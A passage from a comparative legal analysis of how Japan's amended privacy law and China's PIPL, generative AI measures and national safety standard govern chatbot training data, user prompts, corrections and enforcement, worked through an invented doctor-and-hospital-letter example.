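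### The exception for statistics

The reform creates an exception for "the creation of statistics, etc." The PPC's *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026) set out the plan in January, and according to Watanabe, the plan included AI development that can be classed as producing statistics.

The new definition covers extracting and analysing elements of a large amount of information to produce information about overall trends or characteristics, which must not be information about individuals. The PPC's rules must also recognise the activity as unlikely to harm people's rights. Watanabe describes the test as whether the output returns to the individual. Training a general model on the patterns of language can qualify, but a model that scores job applicants or guesses a person's medical history generally cannot.

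The exception removes the need for consent in two situations. In one of them, a developer may collect sensitive data that are already public, no matter who published them, so it could copy the neighbour's post about diabetes. The developer must first publish its name and what it is doing, keep that notice up to date, and use the data for nothing else.

An organisation may also give personal data, including data that are not public, to another organisation that needs them for such work. The government confirmed in the Diet that these data could include medical histories with names attached. Both organisations must publish their names and the planned use, and make a written agreement. The recipient may not use the data for other purposes and generally may not pass them on. A foreign recipient also needs a system for handling the data to Japanese standards.

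The government refused to make hospitals remove names in every case, because many records are free text and removing names from them would be a heavy burden. But a hospital would break the law if it handed over names that the recipient obviously didn't need and that were easy to remove. The responsible minister, a former emergency doctor, gave the example of follow-up images of pancreatic cancer, which are just as useful without the patient's name.

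The exception applies less clearly to a general chatbot, because its answers about politicians and authors are information about individuals. But Watanabe lists a general-purpose AI model among the permitted results. The government also told the Diet that a company would not automatically break the rules if some link to individuals remained despite reasonable technical measures. Ordinary chatbots will therefore probably qualify, but the PPC's rules could exclude some. The upper house asked for safeguards that account for the risk that a model will identify people or infer sensitive facts about them.

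### Fines based on profit

The reform also lets the PPC impose administrative fines for the first time. According to Watanabe, they cover four kinds of conduct:

- misusing personal data, for example by giving them to somebody who is likely to use them illegally
- obtaining personal data by deception or other improper means, or using data obtained that way
- giving personal data to a third party without the necessary consent
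- breaking the conditions of the statistics exception, for example by selling the data or using them for another purpose

The PPC can impose a fine only if the company failed to take due care, the conduct affected more than 1,000 people and the harm was not minor. The amount depends on what the company gained from the conduct, not on its turnover. It is higher for repeat offenders and lower for companies that report themselves.

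Opposition members objected that the fines do not cover poor security, use for a new purpose or the unlawful collection of sensitive data. As a result, an AI developer that scraped medical histories without consent and never invoked the exception could receive an order but probably not a fine, while one that invoked the exception and then broke its conditions could be fined. The government said it had to make a "small start" and would reconsider the fines in a review held every three years.

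Even when the PPC can impose a fine, it may be small. If a data broker sells a list of patients, the PPC can look at the price to see what the broker earned. It would be much harder to work out what a chatbot company earned from a few thousand medical histories among billions of pages. The government also admitted that collecting a fine from a foreign company with no assets in Japan would be difficult.

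The PPC's orders may therefore matter more. The commission will be able to order a company to inform the people affected, and it will be able to ask third parties such as cloud providers to help stop a breach.

The government promulgated the reform on 17 July 2026 as Act No. 56. In August the PPC (2026) was still outlining what government orders and its own rules would have to settle. Some penalty provisions take effect on 17 January 2027, but the government has yet to set a date for the exception and the fines, which must take effect by 16 July 2028, so developers could not yet rely on the exception in December 2026.

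### Supporters and critics

Supporters mainly argue that Japan needs to compete in AI. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, wants the country to be "the easiest place in the world to develop AI apps" (Biometric Update, *Japan introduces new rules on biometric data in APPI amendment bill*). Businesses lobbied heavily while the PPC was drafting the bill and won compromises, according to *Japan data protection overhaul may test PPC's authority to regulate* (Sakamaki, 2026).

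Companies also have a practical case for clearer rules. According to The Legal 500's *Japan*, AI development has raised doubts about whether an AI provider counts as a processor and whether scraping public pages that contain sensitive data breaks the law. The 2023 notice addressed the second question only in vague phrases such as "as far as possible". A developer cannot ask everyone on the web for consent, so a clear exception with published conditions is more realistic than a ban that nobody can fully obey.

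That argument is weaker for hospital records, because a hospital knows who its patients are and can often ask them for consent. The Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communist Party voted against the bill in the upper house, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development*. An amendment to keep sensitive data out of the exception failed. The office of opposition politician Ryo Koriyama warned in slides (2026) that the law could shift towards letting data circulate without involving the people concerned.

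Critics in the Diet also pointed out that a separate statute lets only certified organisations handle medical data, while the new exception is open to any company. The government answered that requiring certification would create a barrier to entry and defeat the purpose of the reform.

An expert witness objected that training a foundation model does not anonymise the data. The government replied that the results would be even more general than anonymised data, so the risk of identifying anyone was extremely low. This is true of a table of average blood pressures, but much less so of a language model, which can memorise some of its training data. The government accepted that no general technique can prove that somebody's data has been completely removed from a model. Even so, it rejected advance review and outside audits, and chose to rely on guidelines and later investigations. How well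 this works will depend largely on whether the PPC has enough staff to check what companies do, and both houses asked for it to have more.

### The doctor and the letter in Japan

The APPI covers foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan in connection with offering them goods or services, according to PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). It therefore applies to the company in the invented example.

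The clinic's page contains no sensitive data, so the company may copy it and train on it if the company has published that purpose. The company does not have to contact the doctor, offer an opt-out or pass a balancing test, and it does not need the new exception. Unlike in India, it does not matter whether the doctor or the clinic put the page online.

The doctor would find the false claim about a suspension harder to challenge in Japan than in Europe. The Act lets people have false data about them corrected only if the company has organised the data so that it can look people up. This right clearly covers a stored profile of the doctor. If the model makes up the sentence each time somebody asks, the company can argue that there is no stored record to correct. The duty to keep data accurate has the same limit, and the company only has to try to meet it. The PPC could still advise the company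 to block the false statement, as it advised OpenAI on other matters, but the doctor might get further by suing for defamation.

The resident who pasted in the hospital letter probably consented to the company obtaining it. If the company had published AI training as one of its purposes, it may also be able to train on the letter by default, which it could not safely do in Europe, Brazil or India. If the resident had opted out, the company should not handle the letter, according to the PPC's position in the OpenAI notice.

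The resident has no general right to deletion on request. The company must delete the letter if it used the letter unlawfully or no longer needs it, or if keeping it is likely to harm the resident's rights or legitimate interests. The company could argue that it still needs the letter for training. If deletion would be very expensive or difficult, the company may protect the resident in another way, so it would almost certainly offer a filter rather than retrain a model.

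Once the exception takes effect, a developer could also get the letter from the hospital without asking the resident, as long as the developer and the hospital both met its conditions. The hospital's doctors would still owe the resident a duty of confidentiality. The health ministry told the Diet that following the new rules would count in a doctor's favour but would not automatically make the disclosure lawful.

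## China: data rules built into the licensing of chatbots

In China, a chatbot that could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and a government filing, and the national standard that supports the filing covers personal data. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a company can launch a chatbot and defend its use of personal data later, if an authority asks.

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) has applied since 1 November 2021 to businesses of every kind and, with some special provisions, to state bodies. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which seven government departments issued in July 2023, add duties for companies that offer such services to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates data protection and also polices what people publish online.

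### No legitimate interests

DigiChina's English translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), lists the legal bases for processing personal data in Article 13. They include consent, a contract with the person, legal duties, emergencies and news reporting, but not legitimate interests. Another basis, which the GDPR lacks, covers personal data that people have disclosed themselves or that others have lawfully disclosed.

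A chatbot company can use its contract with users as the legal basis for processing their questions in order to answer them. It can hardly use the contract as the basis for training on their chats, because it can answer questions without that training, so it needs users' consent. For most of the data it crawls, it needs to rely on the legal basis for public data.

The PIPL covers foreign companies that offer services to people in China or analyse their activities. A Canadian developer that trains on Chinese forum posts and sells its chatbot only in Canada is probably outside the law, unless it built the model to assess the posts' authors. Foreign companies covered by the law must set up an office or appoint a representative in China.

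The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, translation in AGORA) apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt a company that develops a model but doesn't offer it to the public, though the PIPL still applies to its training data. Article 7 requires lawful sources for training data and for any existing model that a company builds on, so an airline that fine-tunes a downloaded model has to check where the model came from.

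Article 9 makes providers responsible as controllers, and providers include companies that sell access through an API. A developer that supplies an airline's chatbot may therefore be a controller in China, although the GDPR would often treat it as a processor. The developer could object that the PIPL also recognises processors, and that a departmental rule cannot override a statute. If the developer is abroad, the airline must also tell passengers who will receive their data and, where it relies on their consent, get separate consent for the transfer. It normally needs a CAC security assessment, a certification or a standard contract as well, though the CAC has exempted some smaller and routine transfers since 2024.

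### The "reasonable scope" of public data

Article 27 lets a company use a person's public data "within a reasonable scope" unless the person clearly refuses. If the use has a major influence on the person's rights, the company needs consent.

This rule is more favorable to developers than India's exclusion in one respect, because it covers any lawfully disclosed data, whoever published them. India's exclusion covers only data published by the person they describe or by somebody with a legal duty to publish them. The Chinese rule therefore covers a company register and a clinic's staff page, but not a leaked patient list. The PIPL still applies to the data this rule covers, so people keep their rights of access, correction and deletion.

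The law does not define "reasonable scope". A developer can argue that training on a page is reasonable because the model learns general patterns of language and nobody studies the individuals. Someone who posted in a hobby forum could answer that a commercial chatbot has nothing to do with why they posted. The developer's argument seems stronger for ordinary training, while the poster's seems stronger for a tool that searches old posts to judge job applicants. Such a tool would probably need consent anyway, because it could have a major influence on the applicants.

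Refusing is also difficult in practice because most people never learn that a crawler has copied their words. Article 17 requires a company to notify people before it processes their data but lets it give notice by publishing its rules. The GDPR's exception for disproportionate effort leads to a similar result.

Sensitive data include health, religion, biometrics, financial accounts, location and all data about children under 14. Article 29 requires separate consent for them, meaning consent that is not bundled with anything else. It is unclear whether this applies to sensitive data that are already public. Article 13 waives consent for lawfully disclosed data, and a developer could argue that Article 29 applies only where consent is required. The more cautious reading is that Article 29 prevails because it is the more specific rule.

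### Stored prompts, complaints and corrections

Article 11 of the Interim Measures requires providers to keep users' inputs confidential. They must not collect unnecessary personal data, illegally keep inputs that identify the user, or illegally pass inputs to others. Other laws determine when keeping or sharing inputs is illegal. The PIPL generally allows personal data to be kept only for the shortest period that the purpose requires, so a company could keep a chat while the user may still return to it, but not for years in case it becomes useful.

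Some rules instead require providers to keep data. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers someone using its chatbot for illegal activities must act against the user, keep the records and report to the authorities. Under China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, a provider may supply AI-generated content without the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months. This duty is much narrower than India's one-year retention rule because it covers unlabelled content, not every conversation.

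Providers must promptly handle requests to see, copy, correct or delete personal data, but there is no fixed deadline like Indonesia's 72 hours. A provider that refuses a request must explain why, and the person can sue. Providers must also set up an accessible complaints portal and publish their procedure and response times. Anyone can use the portal to complain about an answer, even without an account.

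The Interim Measures are unusually specific about what a provider must do when it discovers illegal content. It must stop generating the content, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report it to the authorities. European authorities have mostly let companies choose between using a filter and changing the model.

### Filing before release

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The wording is vague, but it easily covers a popular chatbot that discusses the news. The procedure is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence for a company that cannot launch without it. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, lists the model and algorithm filings for its chatbot Kimi in *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026).

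App stores help enforce the requirement. According to a CAC notice of July 2026, Huawei added a check of AI services' filings and labels to its store. If a foreign service does not comply with Chinese law, Article 20 lets the CAC have other authorities take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking the service.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what a provider should be able to show. It took effect on 1 November 2025, the same day as a companion standard on training data, which Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard* describes. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so it does not formally bind companies. But its introduction, as translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), links it to filing, testing and evaluation, which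 gives companies a strong reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

### The sampling tests

An appendix to the standard suggests how to check compliance. These are its main tests for personal data and content:

| What assessors check | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training items known to contain personal data | 1,000 items, or 10% of them | Consent or another legal ground for every item |
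| The whole training set | 4,000 items | The same, wherever personal data appear |
| User inputs used for training | 1,000 items, or 10% of them | A record of the user's authorisation for every item |
| Material the company collected itself | 1,000 items | A record of collection for every item |
| Training content, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text | At least 96% free of illegal or harmful content |
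| Training content, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% free of such content |
| Answers to risky test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Assessors take another 100 items from the material that the company collected itself and check whether anyone had forbidden their collection. A website can forbid it through robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, and a person can refuse.

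The standard's main text and appendix differ on consent. The main text requires a developer both to obtain consent for personal data and to comply with other legal conditions, which would rule out almost any web crawl. The appendix accepts either consent or another legal ground, as the Interim Measures do. The appendix's version is more plausible, because a technical standard cannot remove a legal basis that a statute provides. In the introduction to its translation, CSET interprets the standard as calling for explicit permission and doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

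Under the rule for personal data, a single unlawful item among the 4,000 sampled means failure. The chance of finding one depends on how common unlawful items are. If one item in every thousand is unlawful, a random sample of 4,000 will miss all of them only about 2% of the time. If the rate is one in 100,000, the sample will miss them about 96% of the time, and a training set of a billion items would still contain 10,000. The test can therefore expose a developer that bought a stolen customer database and made it a large part of its training set, but it offers little protection to a person whose data appears on a single leaked page. Assessors must also decide whether a page that looks lawful falls within the "reasonable scope", and the standard gives no method for doing so.

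The tests of the model's answers protect individuals less. The question bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, but only 20 each have to concern privacy, personal data and damage to reputation. In a bank that only met those minimums, these three subjects would make up 3% of the questions, and a model could get all of them wrong and still pass, because the pass mark is 90% overall. Subversion, separatism and the other risks in the political category require at least 50 questions each. The standard also requires a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords, which must cover political and discriminatory content but does not have to cover personal data.

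### Opting out within four clicks

A company that trains on users' inputs must give them a way to turn this off. If the switch is in a menu, it should be no more than four clicks from the main screen. Assessors also check that the switch works. To opt out, Instagram users in Brazil originally had to take eight steps and give a reason.

The right to turn training off suggests that a company may have it on by default, as American developers do. This may conflict with Article 14 of the PIPL, which requires voluntary, informed and explicit consent. The standard partly addresses the problem by calling for records of users' authorisation. A company might satisfy an assessor with a record that the user accepted its terms, but a court applying the statute could still find that this was not explicit consent to training. The safest design is to ask users separately for consent to training when they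 first open the chatbot.

Article 16 forbids a company from refusing a service because someone withholds or withdraws consent, unless the data is necessary to provide the service. A chatbot can answer a question without training on it, so the company can't deny the chatbot to people who refuse to let it train on their questions. India's Act leaves this point open.

### Which apps the authorities have named

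For an ordinary breach of the PIPL, the authorities can order a correction, confiscate unlawful income and suspend the app. They can impose a fine only if the company refuses to correct the breach, and that fine is capped at 1 million yuan. In serious cases, they can fine the company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of annual revenue, and can fine the managers responsible or ban them from senior posts.

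Much of the visible enforcement consists of public notices naming apps whose operators must fix problems. In May 2025 a centre affiliated with the police named 35 apps, including the well-known chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan. MLex's *Chinese AI startup Kimi, Zhipu among 35 apps cited for data-protection violations* (2025) reports that Kimi had collected personal data with no direct link to its functions, and that Zhipu's app had collected more than users had authorised. The centre tested the apps between 16 April and 15 May, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025), whose title wrongly implies that all 35 were chatbots.

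The authorities named more than 1,100 apps and software components during 2025, according to 新华社's *违规收集使用个人信息 去年超千款App等被通报* (2026). They began a new campaign on personal data in April 2026 and had named a similar number by 19 August. By then they had also told the makers of over 4,000 products to fix problems and penalised more than 400, in some cases by removing them from app stores, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026). On 3 December, IT之家's *违法违规收集使用个人信息，40 款移动应用被通报* (2026) reported that another 40 apps had been named.

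A notice of 11 June shows what inspectors look for. 中央网信办 (2026), the Communist Party office that shares an organisation with the CAC, named 30 apps. Seven had not published their data rules, four kept asking for permissions they did not need, five had not properly listed the outside software that collected data, and 14 had no working way to delete an account. The operators had 15 working days to fix these problems and report back, after which the office would check and decide on penalties.

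Hainan province focused its own checks on generative AI. 刘 (2026), in *海南省网信办通报查处19款违法违规App、微信小程序*, reported on 28 June that the provincial regulator had named eight apps and 11 mini-programs (programs that run inside the messaging service WeChat). Their faults included collecting data unlawfully or too broadly and not stating the purpose. One of the apps interprets medical check-up reports, so its users are in much the same position as the resident with the hospital letter. The regulator ordered the operators to correct the problems by a deadline.

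A second national campaign in 2026 targeted AI services themselves. In its first phase, according to the CAC's July notice, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed nine open datasets. Their targets included poisoned training data, missing labels and models without the required filing. The CAC did not say how many of these cases involved personal data. In September it reported that officials had pressed the operators of four leading chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Wenxin, to check their services, but 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) shows that this concerned content harmful to minors. The campaign's figures are also rough, since September's running total of 5.61 million deleted items is lower than the more than 6 million the CAC had reported in July.

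These notices mostly concern what data an app collects and what it tells users, which an inspector can see on a phone. None explains how officials judged a named chatbot's training data. Officials probably make any such judgement during filing, out of public view.

Courts may eventually say more about outputs. In April 2026 Kimi reportedly gave one user another person's CV, with a real name, phone number and work history. OECD's *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026), a machine-written summary, mentions legal action but no outcome. If the case reaches judgment, Article 69 will help the claimant because it requires a company that harms someone by processing their data to pay compensation unless it proves it was not at fault.

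### The state as regulator and reader

The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent, whereas the CAC is part of the government and shares its organisation with a Party office. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* notes that this office was one of the PIPL's principal drafters. The CAC still has more immediate power over companies than most European regulators, because it can remove an app from every store in the country.

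Enforcement of the PIPL is weak when the complaint is about the state, because the data protection authorities, including the CAC, are themselves part of the government. The law does apply to state bodies, which may process personal data only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require. They must also notify people unless doing so would impede their work. If a state body breaks these rules, Article 68 requires its superior body or the data protection authorities to order a correction.

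The rules also build state access to chats into the operation of a chatbot. The standard requires providers to scan what users type with keywords or classification software, and to suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful content. The Interim Measures require providers to report users who do something illegal, and Article 19 obliges providers to explain their training data to inspectors and give them data and technical support. Inspectors must keep what they learn confidential. The rules thus protect conversations from advertisers and hackers but require the company to monitor them for the authorities. A user who asks about a banned political movement therefore has less reason to trust the confidentiality rule than one who asks about a rash.

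The PIPL requires companies that handle large amounts of personal data to store it in China. It also bars all companies from giving data stored there to a foreign court or police force without approval from the Chinese authorities.

The early check is the best part of the Chinese system because removing an unlawful page before training takes moments, while European authorities are still arguing about what to do once a model has been trained on one. Italy's authority took about 20 months to fine OpenAI, and a court then annulled the fine. But the Chinese check relies on small samples and focuses mostly on political content, and a company's filing does not show people whether their own data were in the training set. Supervision under the GDPR is slower but at least produces published decisions that people can challenge.

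### The clinic's page and the letter in China

The company in the invented example offers its chatbot to people in China, so both the PIPL and the Interim Measures apply. It would need a representative in China and would probably have to complete the filing before launch. If it launched without filing, the authorities could block the chatbot, and the rest of the law would then be of little practical use to the doctor or the resident.

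The company can probably train on the clinic's page. The clinic disclosed the doctor's professional details lawfully, and training on them seems to be within a reasonable scope. The company doesn't need to run the balancing test that the GDPR would require, but it must stop using the page if the doctor clearly refuses.

The false claim about a suspension gives the doctor a strong case. Article 8 of the PIPL requires accurate data, Article 46 gives people a right to correction, and the Interim Measures prohibit providers from infringing anyone's right to reputation. Once the doctor complains, the company has to stop the chatbot from repeating the claim and correct the model, for example by training it further. Further training may only hide the claim, as it hid the postcodes in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so the company should also add a filter. The doctor could also sue for compensation.

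The hospital letter is sensitive data. To train on it, the company needs the resident's separate consent, and must first explain why it needs the letter and how using it could affect the resident. A default setting does not count as separate consent, even if the resident could have turned it off in four clicks.

When the resident asks for deletion, the company must remove the letter from the log and the training set. Article 47 makes an exception where deletion is "technically hard to realize", which resembles the "technical limits" in Brazil's law, but the company must then stop all processing except storage and security. If the model's weights contain the letter, a literal reading would let the company keep the model but not run it. A Chinese court would probably look for a milder remedy, such as a filter that keeps the letter out of every reply. The resident still has a better argument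 than under Brazil's law, because the company cannot continue as before just by saying that deletion is too hard.
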